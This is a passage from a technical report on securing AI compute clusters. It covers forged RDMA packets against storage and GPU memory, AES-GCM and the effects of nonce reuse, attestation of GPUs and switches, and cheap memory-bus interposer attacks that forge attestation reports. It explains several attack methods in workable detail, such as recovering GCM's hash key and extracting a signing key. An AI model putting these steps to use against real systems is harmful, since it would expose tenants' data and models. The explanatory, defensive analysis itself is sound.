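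The researchers measured the damage by attacking NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use another machine's solid-state drives as if they were local. A forged write request let an unprivileged user overwrite any block on the remote drive, regardless of file permissions. A forged completion notice made the client reuse a buffer too early, which sent corrupted data to the drive.

The attacker could also falsify what a client read by sending forged data with the sequence number that the client's card expected next. The forged data reached the client's memory first, and the card discarded the real data as a duplicate because it had the same number. The storage server then reported success as usual, and the client accepted the false contents, although the data on the drive had not changed.

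Software design made a large difference to how vulnerable a system was to this kind of memory corruption. SPDK, a storage library that runs outside the kernel, used a single memory key for all its buffers and a predictable address. The Linux kernel's client registered memory only briefly for each request, and Taranov and colleagues judged it mostly resilient. However, both SPDK and the kernel client accepted forged write requests.

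The team turned on IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic between two addresses. This blocked injection from other machines, but a local attacker could still inject packets. Every user of the card shared the same IPsec protection, so the card encrypted the attacker's packets along with the victim's.

Two further attacks disrupted connections without changing any data. Forged congestion notices, which tell a sender to slow down, cut one RoCE connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. Forged disconnect requests made applications close their connections, even with IPsec on. These requests needed two secret connection keys, but the software that sets up connections sent the keys in plaintext. It also generated them so predictably that, within an hour, the team could find the keys on a machine it had logged in to.

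### Which attacks partitions would stop

Taranov and colleagues do not discuss partitions, so the right-hand column below is derived from how partitions work and assumes that the switches enforce them. Virtual networks serve the same purpose on Ethernet.

| Attack | Where the attacker has to be | Would partitions stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, altering or replaying packets | On the path, at a tapped cable or compromised switch | No |
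| Injecting packets from another machine | On a machine that can reach the victim, with administrator rights | Yes, from outside the victim's partition |
| Injecting packets from the same machine | In an ordinary account that shares the victim's network card | No, because both use the same port |
| Using another client's memory key | In an ordinary account with a connection to the same server | No, because the server has to accept the attacker's packets |
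| Forging congestion notices | On a machine that can reach the victim over RoCE, with administrator rights | Yes, from outside the victim's partition |
| Forging disconnect requests | In an ordinary account on a machine that can reach the victim, with the connection keys | Yes, from outside the victim's partition |

Partitions are therefore a good defence against attackers outside the partition, and correctly configured partitions would stop most of ReDMArk's remote attacks. They protect shared services less well. Even if a storage server is the only full member of its partition, every tenant can reach it, so one tenant could try to send it packets that appear to come from another.

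### What has changed since 2022

Both papers describe cards that are now several generations old. Taranov and colleagues informed Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before submitting their paper, but the paper does not report any fixes. No one appears to have published a repeat of the forging tests on cards from 2025 or 2026, so the attack times may not apply to current hardware.

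Vendors and programmers could fix several of the flaws without changing the protocol. Cards could choose queue pair numbers and memory keys at random, and programs could choose random starting sequence numbers and put their clients in separate protection domains. The connection software could ignore requests from ordinary users. New firmware could also refuse to create two connections to the same destination, though Taranov and colleagues warn that this check might slow new connections and show attackers which destinations are in use.

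Random values would help greatly, but only against an attacker who cannot see the traffic. A fully random memory key has 32 bits. A wrong key sent with the right sequence number breaks the connection, so the attacker gets roughly one guess per 1.6-second pass. Trying every key at that rate would take over 200 years, even if the victim reconnected instantly each time.

Other weaknesses are part of the protocol itself. Adding the sender's queue pair number would require four more bytes in every packet, and the packet format has no field for a cryptographic authentication code. A firmware update cannot add either without breaking compatibility with existing cards that follow the standard. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for a programmable network card, still describes RoCE's memory keys and sequence checks as insufficient, but it cites earlier attacks as evidence.

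The recent experiments concern overload. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how one container can flood a shared network card with RDMA operations. In *MTRDMA* (2026), attacks that exhausted the card's cache slowed the victim by 94.5%, and limits on each tenant's connections and memory regions reduced the slowdown to 0.08%. Sharing a card remains risky, but these results do not show whether a tenant can still forge a neighbour's packets.

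### Inference: what a forged write could do to an AI workload

*Neither ReDMArk nor NeVerMore attacked an AI system. What follows applies their results to the Llama-sized model from the first section and is inference, not an experimental finding.*

RDMA in a GPU cluster often accesses the accelerators' memory directly. Avesani and colleagues describe GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card access GPU memory without first copying the data through the CPU's memory. If a program has registered a GPU buffer for remote writes, a forged packet that passes the card's checks could change that buffer directly.

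A 4,096-byte packet holds 2,048 of the model's 70 billion gradient values. If a forged packet replaced part of a partial sum, the all-reduce would spread the corrupted values to every copy of the model. One enormous value could ruin the update, but engineers would probably notice the jump in the model's error and return to an earlier saved copy, losing the time and computing power used since then. A small change would be harder to notice but less useful to the attacker, since the next step computes fresh gradients from real data. Steering the model would probably take many well-timed forgeries and detailed knowledge of the training run.

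*Cached attention state.* Changes to the KV cache last longer because the model reads the cache for every new token. In the example model, the keys and values for one token in one layer take 4,096 bytes, the amount one packet carries. Random changes would degrade the answer. To make the model continue from a different prompt, the attacker would need access to the model to compute a matching cache, and would then have to forge 80 packets, one per layer, for each token they replaced. The damage would normally stay within one conversation, unless the service reused the cache for other requests.

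A shared cache server that put all clients in one protection domain could also leak conversations. A tenant who guessed another's memory key and address could read that tenant's cache over a legitimate connection, as in ReDMArk's attack on memory access.

Altered weights would affect every answer until the service reloaded the model. The network card can reach weights only in memory that a program has registered, so they are most exposed while they arrive over RDMA, or afterwards if the program leaves that memory registered. The stored copy may be easier to attack. NeVerMore's forged write requests could overwrite any block on a remote drive, so they could alter a file of model weights stored there. Every server that later loaded the file would run the altered model.

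A service can detect altered weights by comparing their cryptographic hash with a trusted value. It has to compute the hash from the data in its own memory, after closing that memory to remote writes. Checking the file on the storage server would miss NeVerMore's forged reads, which changed only the data the client received.

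## How authenticated encryption protects a link

The forged packets in ReDMArk and NeVerMore succeeded because the network card checked only values that an attacker could copy, guess or calculate. Authenticated encryption adds a value that nobody can calculate without a secret key. The usual algorithm is AES-GCM, which Dworkin (2007) specified for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys for the traffic they encrypt.

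### How AES-GCM works

AES is a block cipher. With a given key, it turns any 128-bit block into another 128-bit block that looks random to anyone without the key. Below, E(X) is the result of applying AES to block X. GCM uses AES to produce a stream of random-looking bits and combines that stream with the message, so it never applies AES to the message itself.

Suppose GPU A sends 4,096 bytes of activations to GPU B, and the two agreed on a key when they set up the connection. The data fills 256 blocks of 16 bytes, P₁ to P₂₅₆.

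1. A picks a 96-bit number N that it has never used with this key, usually by counting its messages. Cryptographers call N a nonce or an initialization vector.
2. A appends a 32-bit block number to N and applies AES. Block number 1 is reserved for the tag, so the keystream for the data starts at 2.
3. A combines each data block with its keystream block by XOR (⊕), which flips a data bit wherever the keystream has a 1:

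   Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(N ‖ i + 1)

   The symbol ‖ joins two strings of bits. A second XOR with the same keystream restores the data, so B decrypts in the same way.
4. A computes a tag. It derives a secret block H = E(0), lines up the header, the ciphertext and a final block that holds their lengths as X₁ to Xₘ, and calculates

   S = X₁•Hᵐ ⊕ X₂•Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ•H

   T = S ⊕ E(N ‖ 1)

The dot denotes a special multiplication whose result is always another 128-bit block. A sends the header, the ciphertext and the tag T. B calculates its own tag from what it receives and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

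The header stays in plaintext because switches need it to deliver the packet. In RDMA, it would include the network addresses, the queue pair number and the sequence number. The tag also depends on the header, so if an attacker changes the header to redirect a packet to another queue pair, the tag will no longer match.

A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding. GCM is slightly weaker. Dworkin explains that an attacker can multiply that chance by roughly the number of blocks in the message. For the 4,096-byte example, the chance rises to about one in 2¹²⁰, which is still too small for guessing to be practical.

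Short tags are a weakness. The 2007 rules permit 32-bit tags on messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but for messages of that length the key must change after the receiver has checked 2,048 of them, so a fast link would need thousands of new keys per second. According to NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), the coming revision of the standard will remove tags shorter than 96 bits, though NIST had not yet written the draft at the time.

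### What breaks when a nonce repeats

The keystream depends only on the key and N. If A encrypts two messages, P and P′, with the same pair, both get the same keystream, and it cancels out when an eavesdropper combines the two ciphertexts:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

If two messages are encrypted with the same keystream, an eavesdropper who knows one can read the other. An eavesdropper in a GPU cluster could realistically know one, because some traffic is predictable. Anyone can look up the weights of a published model, and a buffer of zeros encrypts to the keystream itself.

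The damage to authentication is worse because it spreads to other messages. Take the simplest case, two messages of one block each with no header. Each tag is C•H² ⊕ L•H ⊕ E(N ‖ 1), where L is the block of lengths. The last two terms are the same in both tags, so

T ⊕ T′ = (C ⊕ C′) • H²

The attacker has seen everything in this equation except H. GCM's arithmetic allows division by any nonzero block, and every block has exactly one square root, so the attacker can solve for H. Longer messages give an equation of higher degree, which may leave a few candidates for H to try.

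With H, the attacker can intercept any later message, work out E(N ‖ 1) from its tag, and attach a valid tag to different contents. The receiver has not seen this N before, so it has no reason to reject the altered message. Dworkin therefore considers nonce uniqueness almost as important as key secrecy, and requires the chance of any repeat to stay below one in 2³².

Nonces can repeat because of ordinary engineering mistakes. If both ends of a link share a key and start counting at zero, their first messages use the same nonce. Dworkin suggests using 32 bits of the nonce to identify the device and the other 64 as its message counter. A device that loses power might also restart its count from an old value, so it should either agree on a new key or resume from a stored value set ahead of the one that was in use.

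### Why encryption alone is not enough

Without the tag, AES-GCM would still hide data, but an attacker could change it in predictable ways. AI accelerators often store numbers in the 16-bit bfloat format, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The number 1.0 is 0x3F80 in this format. Suppose the keystream for this value happens to be 0xA5C3, so that the ciphertext is 0x9A43. The attacker knows neither the number nor the keystream, but can flip bits of the ciphertext on its way:

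| Change by the attacker | Ciphertext that arrives | After decryption | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0x9A43 | 0x3F80 | 1.0 |
| Flip the first bit | 0x1A43 | 0xBF80 | −1.0 |
| Flip the second bit | 0xDA43 | 0x7F80 | Infinity |

Flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the plaintext, so the attacker only needs to know the layout of the data. Flipping the first bit of every value in a gradient, the sign bit, would reverse the gradient and push the model away from what the examples should have taught it. Flipping the second bit, the top bit of the exponent, turns a gradient value of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶, which is enough to ruin an all-reduce.

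NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is misleading when it says that changes to encrypted traffic are highly unlikely to have a determinable result, especially when the nonce changes with each message. A new nonce changes the keystream, but in counter-based encryption, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext under any keystream. Dworkin describes this weakness and gives it as the reason for combining counter-based encryption with authentication. NVIDIA's design is still sound because it uses an authentication tag.

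An ordinary checksum inside the encrypted data would not stop an attacker from changing the data undetected. With a CRC, the type of checksum RDMA uses, an attacker who flips bits in the data can also flip the checksum bits needed to match, without knowing what the data is.

### Stopping replays with counters

Dworkin states that GCM does not prevent replay by itself, because an exact copy of a message has a valid tag, and he leaves replay protection to the surrounding protocol. In *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025), Ericsson urged NIST to make replay protection a strong requirement, because designers of higher layers often assume that the encryption below already provides it.

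In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, both ends count messages to detect replays. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the receiver takes the nonce from its own counter and ignores any number in the message. Suppose GPU B has accepted 500 messages and an attacker resends message 400. B checks it with nonce 501, gets a different tag and rejects it. The same check detects deleted and reordered messages. If the attacker deletes message 501, B checks message 502 with nonce 501 and rejects it.

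This method needs a link that delivers everything in order. On a network that can lose packets, one loss would make the two counters differ, so each packet has to carry at least part of its number.

RDMA's 24-bit sequence number repeats too quickly to serve as the nonce. *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021) puts the top speed of a Mellanox ConnectX-5 card at 200 million packets per second. At that rate, the number runs through all 2²⁴ values and starts again after 84 milliseconds.

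Taranov's proposal keeps a 64-bit counter at both ends and sends only the lowest 24 bits. The receiver fills in the rest from its own count. An attacker might record packet number 5 and replay it when the receiver expects number 16,777,221, which has the same lowest 24 bits. The receiver would then use 16,777,221 in the nonce, but the sender made the packet's tag with the number 5, so the packet would fail authentication.

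Links between GPUs are faster. The last two rows of this table assume a link that carries 900 GB/s in packets of 256 bytes, or about 3.5 billion packets per second. The packet size is an assumption, not a published figure.

| Counter | Packets per second | Time until it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 200 million | 84 milliseconds |
| 32 bits | 3.5 billion | 1.2 seconds |
| 64 bits | 3.5 billion | 166 years |

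Even with 16-byte packets, a 64-bit counter would last about ten years. A 32-bit counter could work only if the two ends changed keys every second.

The table also shows why fast links should avoid random nonces. Gueron (2026) notes in *DNDK-GCM* that many systems choose nonces at random because keeping a reliable counter is burdensome or prone to errors. NIST limits such systems to 2³² messages per key, which the example link would send in 1.2 seconds. Ericsson wants NIST to forbid random nonces with a fixed key.

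A 64-bit counter would last 166 years on a busy link, but the key needs replacing long before then. GCM's keystream differs very slightly from true randomness, and the difference grows with the amount of data encrypted under one key. Ericsson recommends a limit of 2⁵⁹ blocks per key, set by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. This is about 9.2 billion gigabytes, which a link running constantly at 900 GB/s would carry in 119 days. Dworkin's looser suggestion of 2⁶⁴ blocks would allow about ten years. NVIDIA's software can replace keys automatically, and users can change the default policy.

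### What a switch can read

The formulas are the same wherever the two key holders are, but the protection depends heavily on whether one of them is a switch.

In *hop-by-hop* encryption, each cable has its own key. GPU A encrypts a message for the switch, which decrypts it, looks up the destination and encrypts it again for GPU B. A person who taps either cable gets only ciphertext. But the message is in plaintext inside the switch, so an attacker who controls the switch can read it, or change it and attach a valid new tag.

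In *end-to-end* encryption, only A and B have the key. The switch forwards the ciphertext and reads only the header. It can still drop or delay packets, but B will detect any change to the data or the authenticated part of the header. The tag cannot cover fields that switches must alter, such as the mark that signals congestion, so an attacker can forge them.

| Attacker | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end |
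|---|---|---|
| Taps a cable | Cannot read the data; cannot read headers if the link encrypts them too | Can read headers but not data |
| Controls a switch | Can read and alter everything | Can read headers but not data; can drop or delay packets |

End-to-end encryption is the better choice for a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the operator controls the switches. Hop-by-hop encryption, however, can hide headers from someone who taps a cable, and an operator can use both at once.

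Encryption should end at the component that writes to memory, so that the tag is checked before any data is overwritten. A program could instead encrypt its own data before handing it to RDMA, which would keep the key away from the network card as well, but Taranov points out that this gives direct reads and writes no protection against replay. The receiving card has no key to check the tag, so a replayed message would overwrite newer data before any program noticed.

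### When the switch has to do the adding

An all-reduce can use end-to-end encryption as long as the GPUs do the arithmetic. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces a ring all-reduce among three GPUs. The first GPU encrypts its piece of the gradient and attaches an authentication tag. The second decrypts the piece, checks the tag, adds its own values, encrypts the sum and passes it on. A second round distributes the finished sums. For *P* GPUs this takes 2(*P* − 1) steps, or 14 for eight GPUs, and each GPU encrypts and decrypts at every step. The sums exist in plaintext only inside GPUs that belong to the same tenant.

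Some switches add up the GPUs' values themselves. Each GPU sends its values to the switch once, and the switch sends back the total. *Flare* (2021) describes a design for such a switch and puts the data each machine sends at half that of the best method that doesn't use the switch for adding. For the Llama-sized model on eight GPUs, each GPU would send 2.6 MB per token instead of 4.6 MB. In larger networks, the switches form a tree, and each switch adds up the results from those below it. NVIDIA builds engines for its version, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP), into its NVLink Switch chips.

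A switch cannot sum encrypted values by adding their AES-GCM ciphertexts, because AES-GCM encrypts by XORing data with a keystream. Suppose one GPU encrypts 3 with the keystream value 5, and another encrypts 2 with the keystream value 4. Both ciphertexts are 6, so the switch gets 12. XORing 12 with both keystream values gives 13, but the correct sum is 5. The authentication tags could not be used to check the result either, since neither covers the sum.

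*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) considers leaving training traffic unencrypted for the sake of speed, which gives up the protection entirely. It also considers decrypting and re-encrypting the data inside the switch, which would probably add substantial overhead, according to the paper. The switch would then have access to every GPU's separate contribution, so the tenant would have to trust it as much as a GPU.

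The third is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The paper's example is the Paillier system, in which multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. The paper left testing to future work. Paillier ciphertexts are typically 4,096 bits long, so a sender would have to pack many 16-bit values into each one to avoid a large increase in traffic.

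A lighter method replaces XOR with ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed limit. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) uses it to let participants in joint training add up encrypted gradients. If the limit is 100, for example, one GPU might hide 7 by adding the secret mask 55 and sending 62, while another hides 12 by adding 80 and sending 92. The switch adds these to get 154, which wraps to 54, and the values it receives reveal nothing about 7 or 12. The receivers then subtract the total of the masks, 135, which wraps to 35, and get the correct sum, 19. They need only that total, and *DHSA* (2022) shortens the work of computing it by generating each mask from a small seed, such that the sum of the seeds generates approximately the sum of the masks.

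These schemes protect confidentiality but not integrity. A compromised switch could add 10 to the total, and the receivers would decrypt 29 without any sign of an error. The method also requires whole numbers, so the GPUs would have to convert their floating-point values first. Both papers address federated learning, in which separate parties train a model together and data moves far more slowly than over a link between GPUs.

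For now, a tenant who wants both authenticated encryption and in-switch addition has to trust the switch with plaintext. NVIDIA's confidential computing modes have so far omitted in-switch addition in at least some configurations. The operations guide for these modes (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the functions that manage multicast, where a switch copies one message to many GPUs, as unsupported, and NVIDIA's release notes for its GB300 racks treat multicast and NVLink SHARP as the same feature. Encryption may not be the only obstacle, because the restriction also applies to a mode for Hopper GPUs that leaves NVLink in plaintext. The guide does not cover the newer multi-GPU mode on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid report that GPUs in that mode encrypt every byte of their collective traffic over NVLink, so a switch without the keys could not add up that traffic.

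## Proving which device is at the other end

Authenticated encryption proves only that a message came from a party that holds the key. If a GPU's driver has agreed on that key with an impostor, every message will pass the authentication checks and the impostor can read all of them.

### A man in the middle

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two devices agree on a secret key over a wire that anyone can read. NVIDIA's driver and GPU use it when a confidential virtual machine starts, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

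Suppose both sides use the public numbers 23 and 5. (Real exchanges use far larger numbers or elliptic curves.) The driver picks the secret 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks the secret 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

19⁶ mod 23 = 2 and 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both now have the key 2. An eavesdropper who saw only 8 and 19 could not work it out if the numbers were large.

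However, the operator's host software carries these messages between the driver and the GPU, so it can replace them. Suppose it picks its own secret, 13, and sends 5¹³ mod 23 = 21 to both sides:

| Device | Its secret | Number it receives | Key it computes | How the attacker gets the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 6 | 21 | 21⁶ mod 23 = 18 | 8¹³ mod 23 = 18 |
| GPU | 15 | 21 | 21¹⁵ mod 23 = 7 | 19¹³ mod 23 = 7 |

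The attacker uses the key 18 to decrypt each message from the driver, reads or changes it, and re-encrypts it for the GPU with the key 7. All the tags and message counters are correct. The attacker could also leave the GPU out and imitate it in software.

To prevent this, the GPU signs the exchanged numbers with a private key that the attacker doesn't have. If the attacker replaces 19 with 21, the signature no longer matches. But the driver also needs proof that the signing key belongs to a real GPU, and the customer needs to know what that GPU is running. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

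| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| This message came from the holder of the key | A valid authentication tag | Who holds the key |
| This device is genuine | A signature that leads back to the manufacturer's certificate | Its firmware and settings |
| This device runs approved firmware in the right mode | A signed attestation report that matches the expected values | Whether the approved firmware has flaws, and where the device is |

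An H100 in its normal mode would pass a check that it is genuine, even though host software can read its memory over PCIe.

### From a fused key to the first calculation

NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs prove their identity. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's steps from driver code, intercepted messages, patents and a developer forum.

1. *Identity.* During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read the fused key.

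2. *Firmware.* When the GPU starts, its small internal processors check and launch each other's firmware in turn, beginning with code that nobody can change. The driver supplies some of this firmware through ordinary system memory, where the host could alter it, so the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.

3. *Session keys.* The driver and the GPU open a session with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF. In a typical SPDM session, they settle on a version and algorithms, the driver fetches the device's certificates, and the two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The device signs a record of the whole conversation, so an attacker can neither substitute other numbers nor secretly push the two sides towards a weaker algorithm. On the H100, the resulting master secret produces 44 keys, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and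 out of the GPU.

4. *Certificates.* A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, and the certificates for the GPU's identity and its attestation key are at the bottom. The driver supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier checks each signature and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

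5. *Attestation report.* The GPU derives its attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign a report. If the firmware changes, so does the key. The report has 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. SPDM also lets the verifier send a random number for the device to include in what it signs, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.

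6. *Decision.* The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected values for those versions, and compares every record. If one differs, the GPU fails. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that programs can run on it only after attestation succeeds.

The driver and the GPU therefore have an encrypted session before the verifier has approved the GPU. A customer should not send weights or prompts until the last step is complete.

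The verifier is also only as reliable as the virtual machine it runs in, so a remote customer has to check the processor's attestation too, to confirm that the virtual machine started with the expected software. Intel offers a service that combines the two checks. It sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, verifies the reply and copies the result into a signed token about the whole system. According to Intel's documentation, trust in the GPU depends on the processor's protected environment.

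### Switches and wiring

A switch needs attestation if it handles plaintext. In NVIDIA's standard confidential mode, the NVLinks and NVSwitches are outside the trusted area, so GPUs have to encrypt anything they send over them. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, which leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, is faster but "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data", according to NVIDIA. Such a server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. If one switch ran altered firmware, it could copy the activations that pass through it, even if all eight GPUs passed attestation. The verifier should therefore check the switches' identity and firmware too.

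Twelve valid attestation reports would prove that twelve devices are genuine, but not that they are connected to each other. A dishonest operator could collect some of the reports from another server, or connect a GPU to a device that records its traffic. NVIDIA requires the operator to assign all eight GPUs to one virtual machine and provides a separate verifier for this mode. Its introduction to that verifier does not explain how the wiring is checked.

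Each device could include its neighbours' identifiers in its signed report. In a server where eight GPUs each connect to all four switches, every GPU should list the same four switches and every switch the same eight GPUs. Each of the 32 connections should therefore appear in two reports. A GPU from another server would list the wrong switches, so the verifier would reject the group.

This method would catch swapped devices but might miss a tap, because a recorder on a plaintext link could pass the identifiers along unchanged and copy everything that followed. Encryption between the GPUs, as in NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Blackwell, solves both problems however the operator has wired the server, provided only attested GPUs receive the keys.

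### Attacks on the memory bus

GPU attestation depends on the CPU, and in 2025 researchers published three cheap physical attacks on CPUs. Each used an interposer between the CPU and a memory module.

The attacks exploited how server processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Using a different nonce for each write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store or reconstruct every nonce. Intel's older SGX technology for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB.

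WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded traffic on older DDR4 memory. According to Intel (2025), the team matched ciphertexts to predictable data and built a dictionary to decode later traffic. The team extracted cryptographic keys from SGX, which protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, altered the traffic. Its interposer behaved normally while the server started, then redirected protected addresses to memory the attacker controlled. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros. The attack gave the researchers read and write access to SGX memory, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it also broke AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines. AMD's Milan processors use DDR4, and NVIDIA lists them as supported for Protected PCIe, so GPU servers built with them are probably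 exposed.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in October 2025, extended the recording method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The paper reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The team wanted the key that Intel's processors use to authenticate their attestation reports. Their interposer could watch only one memory channel, so they changed the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. They also repeatedly cleared the cache to force the processor to read from memory.

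Intel's software signs with an elliptic-curve algorithm that picks a new secret number *k* for each signature. It processes *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a table. Each entry always has the same ciphertext at its address, so the researchers could tell which entries the processor read, and therefore what *k* was. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Given *k*, the hash *h* of the signed message and the curve's public constant *n*, anyone can calculate the private key *d*:

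d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)

The team needed only one signature to recover the key. With it, they could forge reports for Intel's confidential virtual machines on any computer, even one with no protection in place. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

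Chuang and colleagues then defeated GPU attestation without extracting any NVIDIA key. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, alongside a forged report for the processor. They tried this on a notebook for running code and a chat interface for a language model, both built with software from Phala Network. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. The attack worked because only the software in the virtual machine linked the GPU's report to the computer the customer was using, and the attackers could pass off any software as trustworthy by forging the processor's report.

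A connection can also lead to the wrong machine without a physical attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the encrypted connections between customers and attested servers. An attacker could relay a genuine server's attestation while the customer encrypted data to a malicious server. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack.

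### How the vendors replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations.

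NVIDIA had promised more in a white paper two months before the disclosure. One of the goals in that paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, is that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". The paper excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks", which does not seem to cover a device that hobbyists can build for under $1,000. NVIDIA also cannot meet the DDR memory goal by itself, because it depends on processor makers that do not offer this protection.

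The vendors' position is reasonable for customers who trust a cloud provider to guard its buildings and mainly fear remote attackers. It is much weaker for customers who chose confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider, because the provider's technicians can open the server.

### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5 with parts that cost $159. The attacker needs control of the host software and one brief visit to the server. When the processor writes to memory, the interposer causes a transmission error and blocks the usual warning. The memory module discards the write, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. This replay attack works because the memory encryption does not guarantee freshness.

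On Intel servers, the team used dropped writes to take over the tables that control which memory a virtual machine can reach. They could then start a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite the record of what it had loaded. Intel's firmware signed a report containing the false record, so the machine passed as a trusted one. This worked even with Intel's stronger optional memory protection. In the default mode, the team could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in plaintext. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success.

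On a GPU server, the forged report could be more dangerous than the borrowed one in TEE.fail. The backdoored virtual machine could use a real, correctly attested GPU in the same server, so it would pass even a perfect check that the processor and GPU belong together. This is an inference from the attack on the processor, not a result the team reported.

Some recent attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious host software can reroute the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks succeed, but the real memory protections remain unset. The attacker can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

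### What the customer still has to trust

Most of the checks on an NVIDIA GPU rely on NVIDIA, which controls the root certificate, signs the firmware and the list of expected measurements, and runs the revocation service.

Anyone who stole the manufacturer's keys could issue a valid certificate for a GPU that existed only in software. Stealing a single chip's key would let an attacker impersonate that chip. None of these attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but on some AMD processors this can be done without opening the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

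Firmware signing shows that NVIDIA released the code, but the code may still be unsafe, and outsiders cannot easily inspect it because much of it is closed. An outdated version with a known flaw could also pass verification, because the verifier looks up the expected values for whatever version the GPU reports. To prevent this, NVIDIA has to revoke the old version's list of expected values or the customer has to set a minimum version.

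*Revocation* works only after someone discovers a compromise. The key in the TEE.fail attack came from a machine that Intel rated as fully trusted. If Intel revoked that key, an attacker could use the same equipment to extract another from a different server. DDRop steals no key, so there may be nothing to revoke until someone identifies the server. The operator could also block the verifier's connection to the revocation service, so the verifier should reject a GPU whenever the service doesn't respond.

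Better memory encryption needs new processors, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for them unrealistic, so it proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run. Chuang and colleagues describe similar measures that some services have begun to adopt, such as verifying that a server is in a secure data centre or accepting only processors from an approved list. These measures would have made it harder to use a stolen key on a computer elsewhere. But someone, usually the operator in a rented cluster, still has to confirm where each server is and who can open it.

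## Protecting PCIe between processor and accelerator

A technician who opens a server to reach its memory can also reach its PCIe slots. Engineers routinely use bus analysers to find faults in PCIe devices, so recording an unencrypted link takes only ordinary test equipment. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, lists analysers, interposer cards and tampered switches as the threats that motivated PCIe's encryption feature, which the standards body PCI-SIG published in 2021. Solomon argues that such attacks seemed very unlikely when companies ran their own data centres, but became plausible once companies moved to shared buildings that might be half a world away.

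Host software can get the same data without any equipment. PCIe devices read and write processor memory directly, and the IOMMU translates the addresses they use. For an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor writes the translation tables (Intel, 2022). A malicious hypervisor could add an entry that gives a network card access to the page holding a tenant's prompt. The IOMMU would then allow the card to read the page, and the card could send it to another machine.

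Devices cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. According to AMD, its SEV-SNP technology treats every device access as if it came from untrusted host software, so even the GPU can use only the memory that the virtual machine shares.

### Copying through a bounce buffer

A bounce buffer is a shared area of memory that holds only encrypted data. Suppose a confidential virtual machine wants to send a piece of the model's weights to an H100:

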